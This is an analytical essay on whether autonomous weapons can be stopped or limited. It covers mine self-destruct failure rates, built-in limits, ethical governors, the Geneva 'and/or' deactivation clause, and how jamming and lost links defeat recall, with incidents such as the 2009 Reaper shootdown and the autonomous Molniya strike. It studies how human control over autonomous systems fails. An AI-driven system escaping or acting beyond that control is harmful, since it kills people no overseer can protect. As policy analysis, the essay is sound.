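The back-up must therefore work at least 99% of the time. Splitting the job this way makes the standard much easier to test. At 95% confidence, testing the 1-in-1,000 limit directly would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, as with command destruct. Testing the 10% limit on self-destruct failures takes only 29 trials without a failure, and testing the 99% requirement for the back-up takes 299.

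The saving assumes that the self-destruct and the back-up fail independently, however. The number of mines left live depends on how well the back-up works in the 1,000 whose self-destruct has failed. Sharing a battery usually helps, because a battery that dies early stops the mine from blowing up anyone, even though it also stops the self-destruct. A mine stays dangerous if its clock stops and its battery lasts longer than it should.

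The other 990 mines still contain explosive and look just like the 10 live ones from the outside, so a clearance team has to treat all 1,000 as dangerous. A self-destruct mechanism also doesn't protect anyone who steps on a mine before it is due to self-destruct. In the example, the mines could account for 300,000 live mine-days in the first month (10,000 × 30). The 10 that stay live would take more than 80 years to add another 300,000. The benefit comes after the first month, because 10,000 ordinary mines could add 300,000 mine-days every month until somebody cleared them.

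### How well self-destruct works in the field

The main evidence from combat comes from the 1991 Gulf War, and it is disputed. American forces reportedly used about 118,000 self-destructing mines. At their rated failure rate of 0.01%, about 12 would have failed to self-destruct. A contractor clearing just one of seven sectors in Kuwait found 1,977 such duds, according to *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, a summary by the watchdog group POGO of a 2002 report from the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. POGO adds that other government studies found failure rates between 7% and more than 10% for an artillery-delivered anti-tank mine called RAAM.

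If the contractor identified the mines correctly, 1,977 duds out of 118,000 mines is a failure rate of at least 1.7%, more than 160 times the rated figure. The rate would have been about 12% if all seven sectors had each held that many duds, but there is no good reason to assume the mines fell evenly. The Department of Defense (2004) objected that GAO had confused landmines with other unexploded ordnance and so exaggerated how often the mines fail.

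The gap may be partly because the two sides counted different things. The limits in Amended Protocol II apply to activated mines, so a mine that breaks on landing and never arms isn't a failure under the protocol, though a clearance worker would call it a dud. The Kuwaiti count also doesn't show how many of the 1,977 could still have gone off, since some could have had flat batteries. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how many live mines remained, but they make it hard to believe that the 0.01% rating could predict how many mines a farmer would find.

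Most countries have joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits all anti-personnel mines, even those designed to destroy themselves. The United States never joined, and its presidents have disagreed about how much weight to give a built-in limit. In 2020 the Trump administration allowed commanders to use self-destructing anti-personnel mines outside Korea in exceptional circumstances. President Biden confined American use to the Korean Peninsula in 2022, but in November 2024 he agreed to give Ukraine anti-personnel mines that stop working when their batteries run out.

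### Limits on time, area, targets and number of attacks

Unlike a mine, an autonomous weapon may travel a long way in search of a target, so it needs limits on more than time. In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and also that people be able to intervene. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) takes the Pentagon's directive to mean that the department can't field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography.

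Time is the easiest limit to enforce, because a clock needs no outside information and an enemy can't jam it. Fuel is an even better limit, because software can't extend it. But the right duration is hard to choose. If a commander sets a munition to search for six hours and the two sides agree to a ceasefire after one hour, the munition could still break the ceasefire during the next five.

An area limit depends on the weapon measuring its position accurately. Many weapons use satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can jam or fake. A weapon can fall back on inertial navigation, which works out its position from its own movements, but the errors grow over time, by about one nautical mile (1.85 km) an hour in a good aircraft system. After two hours, a weapon confined to a circle 10 km in radius would have to turn back 3.7 km short of the edge for its operators to be reasonably sure it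 would stay inside. That leaves about 40% of the area to search. The errors grow much faster in small, cheap drones, which would soon have almost no usable area left.

Keeping a weapon inside a set area doesn't help much if the area also contains things it shouldn't hit. In one exercise with the Mark 35, a destroyer detected what its crew took to be the target submarine and fired a practice torpedo. The torpedo ran to the search area, found something and hit it hard, but the target submarine was elsewhere. NavWeaps reports unofficial speculation that it had struck a foreign submarine spying on the exercise. A boundary is a poor safeguard in a town, though it works well in a stretch of sea or desert where nobody else is likely to be.

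Limits on target type are only as reliable as the sensor that applies them. A munition that homes on radar signals won't attack a bus, because buses don't emit them, although it could attack a civilian radar. If a weapon instead uses a camera and software to identify "military vehicles," the limit depends on the same software that might mistake a bus for one.

A limit on the number of attacks caps the harm even if every other part of the system is wrong. A loitering munition with one warhead can make only one mistaken attack. Launching many munitions weakens this protection. Suppose a force launches 100, and each has a 5% chance of attacking the wrong thing. If the errors are unrelated, about five attacks will go wrong, and the chance of more than 15 is tiny. But if all 100 have the same fault, triggered by a particular kind of bus, and enough of those buses are nearby, nearly all the attacks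 could go wrong at once. The force could limit the whole group to ten attacks, but the munitions would then have to share a count over the radio links that built-in limits are supposed to make unnecessary. Sending only ten munitions would be safer, but it would give up much of the reason for having 100.

Somebody has to choose these limits before launch. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", based on the documents in which patients set out what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would agree in advance what a weapon may do, after working with it in trials and simulations. The simulations would slow down a system that acts too fast for people to follow, and speed up one that spends weeks crossing an ocean. The directive would let commanders think carefully when they have time to, and leave a record of who authorised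 what. Devitt doesn't say what the limits for any particular weapon should be. The directive may also share a weakness with patients' instructions, which are least useful when patients fall ill in a way they hadn't imagined.

### Rules inside the weapon

Some researchers want to build legal and ethical rules into the weapon as well as physical limits. The best-known proposal is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist. It is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Arkin's governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out.

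By default, the governor does not allow the robot to fire. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor compares it with a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It blocks any attack that would break one of these prohibitions or that the robot's orders do not require. If the attack passes both tests, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and an aiming point that would keep that harm proportionate to the military value of the target. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

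Arkin argues that robots could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do, because they don't act out of fear or revenge and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves. A governor would also check every attack, including those too fast for a person to review, and wouldn't need a radio link.

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objects that the governor can check only a finite set of behaviours, while war produces more situations than anyone can write programs for. He also complains that people have to adjust it because it doesn't learn by itself. He worries mainly that such a governor would block legitimate attacks and make the weapon useless. But a finite set of checks can also let through attacks it should block.

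Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of which would be wrong. In 15 of those, the target is too close to a hospital marked on the robot's map, so the governor blocks them. In the other five, the robot's software has labelled a bus as a troop carrier. The governor checks that label against the rules and finds no violation. Adding more rules about troop carriers won't help, because the software makes the error before the governor applies any rules.

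Arkin's rule that the robot must hold fire unless it has positive grounds to attack is a partial answer. If the software can't identify an object with enough confidence, the robot doesn't shoot, even if nobody wrote a rule for that situation. This should cover many unforeseen cases. The rule fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong identification, as image-recognition systems can when an image is unlike their training data. A separate sensor that works on a different principle, such as a heat camera checking an ordinary one, would catch some of these errors, provided the same disguise or decoy doesn't fool both.

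Rules can also conflict. Musandu proposes that a weapon disarm itself if it can no longer move or if non-combatants capture it. Another of his rules has the weapon destroy itself if it can no longer move. If two rules apply at once, the system waits for fresh sensor data before acting. Under these rules as written, a robot that lost a track in a village street would trigger both rules, wait, find that it still couldn't move, and trigger them both again. It would stay armed, which both rules were meant to prevent. Ranking the two rules would easily fix this, but somebody has to spot each such conflict first, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 with 10 rules to 4,950 with 100.

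Limits on flight time, fuel and warheads avoid this problem because they don't depend on the weapon assessing its situation correctly. A munition that has misclassified a bus as a troop carrier will still come down when its fuel runs out, although it may hit the bus before then.

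## The views that a stop comes too late or costs too much

An operator may not realise that a munition is attacking a bus until the munition explodes. By then a stop command is useless, however good the radio link. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, therefore want human judgement to come before an attack. Some military planners object to human supervision for a different reason, fearing that a force that waits for people will lose to one that doesn't.

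### Judgement before the attack

The law of war protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, from November 2026, Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told NPR she doubts that autonomous weapons can distinguish these soldiers from those still fighting, because machines don't understand context as people do. Raised hands are easy to recognize, but it is harder to tell whether a man crawling away from his rifle has given up or is looking for cover. A weapon that gets this wrong may be working normally, and its supervisor may not notice a problem until it has fired.

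Suppose an autonomous machine gun covers a trench where five soldiers are trying to surrender. It recognises a surrender 80% of the time, so on average it will wrongly kill one of the five. Now add a supervisor who can stop the gun instantly, but who notices the problem only after the first wrongful death. The chance of at least one such death is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

so the stop reduces the average from 1 death to 0.67. If 50 soldiers were surrendering, the same stop would reduce it from ten deaths to one. A stop is worth most against a weapon that would keep repeating its mistake. It does much less about a weapon that attacks once or rarely errs. (A supervisor who saw the raised hands before the gun fired would do better than this.)

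The other main concern is unpredictability. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. But attackers have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage before they attack, and they can't do that for an unknown target in an unknown place. The duty in Article 57 to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful is an additional safeguard, so being able to stop the weapon later doesn't excuse a commander from making that judgement beforehand.

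The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to limit the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank qualifies, but a civilian bus doesn't, because it becomes a military objective only if an army uses it, for example to carry troops. Under this rule, a weapon would never have to determine whether a soldier was surrendering or whether a bus was being put to military use. It could still mistake an ordinary bus for a troop carrier, or attack a tank whose crew was trying to surrender. Stop Killer Robots would also ban weapons that people can't meaningfully control. The coalition says control requires users to understand how a system functions and to limit what it does.

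A ban would have a drawback if autonomous weapons turned out to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, who also shoot people trying to surrender. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a UN meeting in September 2026 that such weapons have "big advantages" for complying with the law of war, but its delegate offered no evidence.

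None of these organisations wants to abandon the stop, which can still prevent further wrongful deaths even if it comes too late to prevent the first. Human Rights Watch asked states to keep in their draft text the ability to deactivate or neutralise an autonomous weapon, in a statement delivered in Geneva on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted states to keep every element of the draft.

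### The argument from speed

The "sensor to shooter cycle" is the time between detecting a target and firing at it. According to NDTV, the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 predicts that AI will shorten this cycle and increase the tempo of operations. The doctrine cites both adversaries' progress in AI and the speed of future war as reasons for possibly adopting "completely autonomous systems".

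The argument is easiest to see in missile defence. If 12 missiles arrive over one minute and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each interception, the operator gets through six of them and the other six go unopposed. A system that fires unless somebody stops it could engage all 12. (The figures are illustrative. An operator who could approve the whole salvo at once would also do much better.)

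But the example counts against requiring approval for every shot, not against having a stop. A stop causes no delay unless somebody uses it. It does require a working link to the weapon and somebody to watch the weapon. If one person can supervise five drones, a force sending 500 needs 100 supervisors. And if drones must return when they lose contact, an enemy with a good jammer can force them back. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

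UK defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Semafor. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes. The official may well be right about the adversaries, but copying them wouldn't necessarily help, because a weapon that attacks the wrong things wastes ammunition and may kill friendly troops. A senior US special operations officer similarly warned that troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

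The American doctrine also acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them, and it warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that automation doesn't replace human thinking and that commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area. The passage on complete autonomy is in a chapter about the future and says only that the military "may" need it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

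Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier whose AI the military has used in operations against Iran, fell out with the department after insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

Speed also matters much less when the target is a building, which will still be there in an hour, than when it is an incoming missile, which leaves seconds to decide. Weeks before the revised doctrine came to light, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help prevent targeting errors, for instance by adding a check before an attack that automatically compares the planned target with public maps and flags anomalies for a person to review.

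If a battle really is too fast for people to approve attacks, it is probably also too fast for them to stop many attacks. The humanitarian groups and the planners could agree on this, but the humanitarian groups conclude that a force shouldn't use such weapons where they might kill the wrong people, while the planners conclude that it may have to use them anyway, with less supervision.

### The deactivation clause in the Geneva draft

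States have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that includes the landmine rules in Amended Protocol II. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objector can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted "elements" for a possible new agreement. Their mandate left open whether the agreement would be binding.

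The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December 2025, prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, which addresses the humanitarian groups' worry about unpredictability. It also calls for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, which would let a military argue that fast fighting warrants less of it.

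The draft then lists measures that states "should" take to ensure this judgement and control. One is to make sure people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" to give it a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism. The Geneva draft doesn't define "self-neutralisation mechanism", a term Amended Protocol II uses for a device that makes a mine inoperable without destroying it.

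Because the Geneva clause uses "and/or", a state could comply with a munition that operators can recall but never expires, or with one that expires but can't be recalled. A munition that can search for six hours and has no radio satisfies the clause if it disables its own warhead when the battery runs low, even though nobody could stop it from attacking a bus in the first hour. By contrast, Amended Protocol II requires scattered anti-personnel mines to have both a self-destruct mechanism and a back-up, and limits how often each may fail. The Geneva clause sets no failure rates, doesn't define "timely", and doesn't specify who must be able to deactivate the weapon.

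There is a reasonable case for giving states a choice. A torpedo deep under water can't receive an ordinary radio signal, so a strict duty to provide a remote stop could rule out autonomous torpedoes. A self-destruct mechanism would add little protection to a ship's gun with its crew beside it. But many weapons could have both a remote stop and a self-destruct mechanism, and a clause that required both "where feasible" would have suited them better.

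Other measures in the draft limit the damage a weapon can do when nobody can recall it. States should restrict its targets, duration, area and number of engagements. They should also ensure that it can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. If states followed all of this advice, the munition without a radio would at least search only a small area for a short time.

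INHR, an organisation that brings together experts from leading military AI states, wanted more graduated control than a single off switch. It told the governmental experts that people should be able to slow, pause, modify or end a weapon's autonomous activity as circumstances change, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

### From the December draft to the September text

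The experts adopted their final text by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, though the official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. The deactivation clause probably survived. INHR described it as part of the draft on 31 August, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not list deactivation among the cuts. It is unclear whether the final wording still says "and/or". Other parts of the text changed considerably.

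| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" a built-in mechanism | Probably still there; exact wording unclear |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law | States "shall refrain" | Removed by the chair on 3 September |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | No mention |
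| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | No mention |
| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Weapons sent against a specific target that people chose | No express exclusion | Outside the text |

The last change directly affects the deactivation clause, because the clause does not apply to weapons outside the text. Brazil understood the change as meant to leave out ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, but pointed out that a munition sent after one specific target might circle for hours or even days while the situation around the target changed. It proposed excluding a weapon only if people had also chosen the time and circumstances of the attack. Pakistan worried that a group defined only by its characteristics could count as a "specific group of targets", and Switzerland warned that the phrase could cover all the tanks in a populated area. Hours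 before the adoption, the chair put on record that the phrase means a group that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, and not a whole category.

The order of the words in "human judgement and control" matters because if "human" describes only the judgement, software could arguably exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original order but accepted the new one because the text elsewhere made clear that humans exercise the control.

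The sharpest disagreement was over whether weapons should have to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. These words were absent from the December draft, appeared in the versions discussed in 2026, and were left out of the final text. Pakistan's delegate argued that commanders can't judge an attack's effects in advance unless the weapon is predictable and reliable, and that investigators can't hold anyone to account afterwards unless its actions are traceable and explainable. The United States replied that the law of war contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. Russia objected that nobody had defined the terms. Turkey said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September. Turkey's objection is reasonable, but it asked only for a qualifier such as "adequately", and the final text omits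 even that weaker version. According to the chair, the final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Most of the objections at the meeting were about legal wording, and speed hardly came up. The closest objection was Turkey's request that measures against bias not discourage AI that can keep working under jamming. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey also stated before the adoption that the text doesn't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. That reading fits the "and/or" clause, which a weapon can satisfy even when no one is in contact with it.

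### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Of these, 70 were parties to the treaty, about 55% of all parties. This majority was not enough, because the conference does not decide by majority vote.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States wanted five years to draft non-binding guidelines instead, NPR reported. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the United States and Russia had both argued that existing law is enough. Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol, according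 to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). It took this position even though few armies have more to gain from drones that keep attacking under jamming.

The conference ended in a compromise in the early hours of 21 November. A group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, Anews reported, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

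The mandate is still stronger than the one the previous review conference produced. In 2021 Russia, the United States, India and Israel were chiefly responsible for blocking negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference agreed only to ten days of further discussion in 2022. This time the experts start with an agreed text and must produce an instrument from it, though that instrument may be voluntary.

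States that want stricter rules could negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, so a separate treaty might have enough support. It could replace "and/or" with "and" and ban weapons that target people. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia are unlikely to join.

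## Does the stop command arrive?

A duty to deactivate a weapon in time, like the one in the Geneva draft, is useful only if the command reaches the weapon. The weapon may be below the horizon, a jammer may drown out the signal, or a fire may have destroyed the receiver. Some drones now flying in Ukraine appear to have no receiver.

### How a control link works and fails

A control link carries commands to the weapon and usually brings video and flight data back to the operator. The simplest kind is a direct radio path. The frequencies that drones commonly use travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying drone from a distant operator. Over flat ground, the greatest distance in kilometres is roughly

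d ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. If the operator's antenna is on a 10 m mast, a drone flying at 100 m can receive commands up to 54 km away. At 5 m the limit is only 22 km, and hills, trees and buildings shorten both distances. An attacking drone comes down towards its target, so it tends to lose the link just when its operator is most likely to want to call it off.

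To reach farther, crews relay their commands through a satellite. The Predator, an older and smaller relative of the Reaper, could use either method, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on one that disappeared in 2017. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 km up, so a command takes about a quarter of a second to go up and back down, and the video takes as long to return. A more serious weakness is that the link depends on a ground antenna, the satellite and the drone's dish, which has to keep pointing at the satellite while the drone turns.

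A jammer transmits noise on the link's frequencies, and the receiver can't decode the command if the noise is too strong compared with it. In open air, radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 km from it, the noise arrives 100 times as strong as the command. An attacking drone flies away from its operator and towards the defenders' jammers, so a command is less likely to get through as the drone nears its target. The jammer is far from the operator's antenna, so the operator may still receive the drone's video and see it making a mistake without being able to stop it.

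A stop command is easier to get through than ordinary video because it is so short. Video might take two million bits a second, while a transmitter could send a coded stop at 100 bits a second. At the same power, each bit of the stop then carries 20,000 times as much energy, which more than makes up for the 100-fold disadvantage in the example. The catch is that a 100-bit message takes a full second to arrive. That hardly matters for a drone cruising towards a border, but it is a long time for a munition that is already diving. (These figures are illustrative.)

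Damage can disable any kind of link. In June 2015 a fuel leak started a fire in a Predator's engine compartment. The U.S. Air Force found that the fire damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls. As a back-up, the Predator had an emergency route to follow if it lost contact, but it could no longer fly that route.

### What a weapon does when it loses contact

Somebody chooses the lost-link behaviour before anything has gone wrong. The Predator's pilot, for example, entered a route for the aircraft to fly by itself if the satellite link failed. Designers have five main options, and all of them can go badly.

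Returning to base saves the drone, and it suits a large aircraft over friendly territory. But the drone has to know where it is, and an enemy who jams the control link may be jamming satellite navigation too. The route can also go out of date during a long mission and lead through airspace that other aircraft are now using.

Loitering gives the crew time to restore the link, and if the drone climbs while it circles, it can come back above the operator's horizon. But if the link stays down, the drone burns the fuel it needs to get home. Landing at once makes sense for a small quadcopter above its own troops. Over enemy lines, landing gives the drone to the enemy, and over a town the drone might come down on a road.

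Self-destruct keeps the weapon out of enemy hands, but the weapon is lost every time the link drops. Suppose a force flies 1,000 missions, loses the link on 200, and regains it within ten minutes on 180 of those. Immediate self-destruct would destroy 180 drones needlessly. Waiting ten minutes would save them, but a Reaper, which usually cruises at about 370 km/h, covers 62 km in that time and could cross a border.

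The last option is to continue the mission. This is attractive in combat because jamming no longer protects the target. It is also the only option of the five that lets an attack go ahead when nobody can call it off.

An enemy can trigger lost-link behaviour by jamming, and the behaviour doesn't always work. On 4 September 2017, a Predator crew took over an aircraft 16 hours into a mission in the Middle East or Central Asia. Within a minute they lost both video and control. The aircraft should then have flown its emergency route, but radar controllers and a nearby fighter couldn't find it there or near its last known position. According to the U.S. Air Force, investigators found neither the wreckage nor the reason for the lost link.

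### The Reaper of 13 September 2009

In 2009, American controllers lost the link to an armed Reaper over Afghanistan, and the drone was heading for the border with Tajikistan. Whatever lost-link behaviour it had was evidently not keeping it in Afghan airspace. Commanders sent an F-15E from Bagram Airfield to shoot it down before it reached Tajik airspace, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, whose account relies on a New York Times report about Pentagon documents released by WikiLeaks. The fighter's Sidewinder missile knocked out the Reaper's engine. At the last minute, the controller got the link back and steered the drone into a remote mountainside.

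United States Air Forces Central said that day only that a manned aircraft had taken "proactive measures". Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* reports that, according to a spokesman, the order to fire came only after the crew had tried every way of regaining control. The magazine called it the first time a pilot had been forced to shoot down an errant drone.

With the radio link dead, the last remote-kill mechanism was another weapon. A missile can work even if the target's receiver and software don't, so it can stop a drone with a broken radio or one that an enemy has taken over. But somebody has to know where the drone is, and a shooter has to get there in time. Suppose a fighter flying at 900 km/h starts 200 km behind a Reaper that is flying away at 370 km/h. The fighter catches up after about 23 minutes, by which time the Reaper has flown another 140 km.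 The fighter therefore has to take off while other options are still being tried, though the order to fire can wait until they have all failed.

The missile left the Reaper without an engine, so it was going to come down somewhere. The restored link let the controller choose where. A force that shoots at its own drone therefore has good reason to keep trying to regain the radio link.

### The S-70, and drones that nobody stopped

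Russia also had to shoot down its own drone on 5 October 2024. The S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealth drone, flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory (RAND, *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine*, 2024). A Russian fighter followed and brought it down with a short-range missile (The War Zone, *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone*). Video appears to show that the fighter was a Su-57, one of Russia's most advanced (The Aviationist, *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down*, 2024). UK Defence Intelligence concluded that the Russians had simply lost control of the drone (Kostina and Kizilov, *UK Defence Intelligence comments on Russia downing its own latest drone*, 2024).

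The American pilot in 2009 fired over a remote area that the enemy's air defences didn't cover, while the Russian pilot had to risk a crewed aircraft over heavily defended territory. Photographs of the wreckage were online the same day, so if the shot was meant to keep the drone's secrets from Ukraine, it came too late to do so completely.

Sometimes no interceptor arrives. On 10 March 2022 a six-tonne Soviet-era Tu-141 drone flew out of Ukraine, crossed Romania and Hungary, and crashed near student housing in Zagreb, Croatia. The explosion damaged about 40 parked cars but injured nobody, according to Euronews (2022). RFE/RL reported that the drone had spent almost an hour over three NATO countries without a response. Early Croatian findings were that it had lost its control signal and flown until its fuel ran out, according to The Aviationist (2022). Russia and Ukraine both denied launching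 it, so it is unclear who could have stopped it, or whether they tried.

Stray Ukrainian drones gave the Baltic states a similar problem in March 2026, when they came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station. Nobody intercepted any of them, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). The drone that exploded in Latvia appeared on Latvian radar only about ten minutes before impact. Russian interference with satellite navigation probably caused the incidents, rather than a broken command link, but other countries still had to stop weapons that Ukraine had lost.

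On 19 May a Romanian fighter shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia, about a quarter of an hour after it crossed the border. According to Japan Today's *Ukrainian drone shot down by NATO jet over Estonia*, the military had been tracking the drone before it arrived, and the fighter was already in the air on a training flight. Interception remains uncertain even with a prompt response. When a drone briefly entered Latvia on 27 November, the authorities sent up fighters and an interceptor drone, but the interceptor's flight did not show where the intruding drone had come from or whether it had been destroyed (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

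### How jamming changed the drones in Ukraine

For much of the war in Ukraine, operators flew small attack drones by radio all the way to the target. Jamming was a cheap defence because a drone that lost contact with its operator usually missed. Both sides have responded by making their drones less dependent on radio.

One response is to let software finish the attack on a target the operator has picked, even if the link fails. Ukraine began using this on a large scale in short-range drones in 2025 and in longer-range fixed-wing ones in 2026, according to Trench Art. Kohanets reports in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that Russia has put automatic lock-on into the Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone.

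Suppose jamming cuts the link near the target in 60 attacks out of 100. If operators fly the drones by hand, those 60 mostly miss, and operators can still call off the other 40. Automatic lock-on lets those 60 attacks continue without the link, so more attacks succeed, but operators can't call those 60 off. The period without control is short, however, because a person has already chosen the target and the drone may be only seconds away.

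Another response is to replace the radio with a glass fibre that unwinds behind the drone. Fibre is immune to jamming and works below the horizon. The operator sees clear video and can turn the drone away until it is physically too late. Among weapons that people steer, it probably offers the best chance of recall, as long as the fibre doesn't snap. But the fibre adds weight. A fibre-optic Molniya would have a smaller warhead and a range of up to 20 km, according to the Institute for the Study of War, while the ordinary version has a declared range of up to 40 km.

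Software can also replace satellite navigation and get drones to their targets through heavy jamming, as IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes. Outlook India points out that resisting jamming doesn't by itself make a drone autonomous, because a person may still have to approve the target. A drone that finds its own way can also carry a radio to receive a stop command. One Russian AI drone that Ukraine examined in 2025 could navigate without satellites but still had a mobile-phone link, according to Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine’s electronic warfare* (2025).

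### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A newer version of the Molniya has no control link. On 3 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers around the city of Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). Three days later one exploded beside a petrol station in the city, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

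Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports the findings of a New York Times investigation into the strike. Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators examined wreckage from this drone and others like it. They found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Its computer was not encrypted, so the experts could read its stored terrain images and its code, which indicated what kinds of target it was trained to recognise. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that it then chose what to hit there, probably propane tanks. It failed to get round a building next to the station and exploded nearby, according to The Insider.

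Without antennas, the drone can't receive a stop command, whether it is choosing its own target or following a preset route. It also can't send back video that might show an operator something was wrong. The missing antennas alone wouldn't prove that software chose the target, since, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes, a drone could fly a preset route. The code is stronger evidence that software made the choice, but it comes from Ukrainian investigators, who are a party to the war. Times reporters did see Nvidia computers inside two similar drones.

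A stop command might not have saved anyone in Zaporizhzhia even if the drone could have received one. According to investigators, Russian operators deliberately sent it to attack a petrol station, although they hadn't planned for it to hit the building. But operators also couldn't recall a drone of this design if they aimed it at a military depot and then learned that civilians were sheltering inside.

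The drone does have a kind of self-destruct. A separate circuit sets off the explosive if somebody opens the top cover, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). This protects the technology from inspection, but makes an unexploded drone more dangerous to whoever finds it. Ukraine has shot down AI Molniyas with small interceptor drones, but this doesn't give Russia a way to call off its own attack.

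Russia could have kept a way to recall the drone without giving up much concealment. Detectors find drones by picking up their transmissions, and a receive-only radio emits almost nothing. A small receiver for a single coded stop command would let commanders cancel an attack after a ceasefire or a late warning about civilians, at least where jamming was light enough for the message to get through. It would add some weight and cost, and an enemy might try to forge the command. According to Meduza, Ukraine is also testing systems that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, so it faces the same choice about whether to include a receiver.

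### Measuring whether the command gets through

Crash totals are a poor guide to how often a stop command would arrive. By 2014 the Washington Post had counted 418 major crashes of American military drones since 2001, according to Smithsonian magazine, but pilot error or manufacturing defects caused some of them. A drone that loses its link and flies safely home isn't counted.

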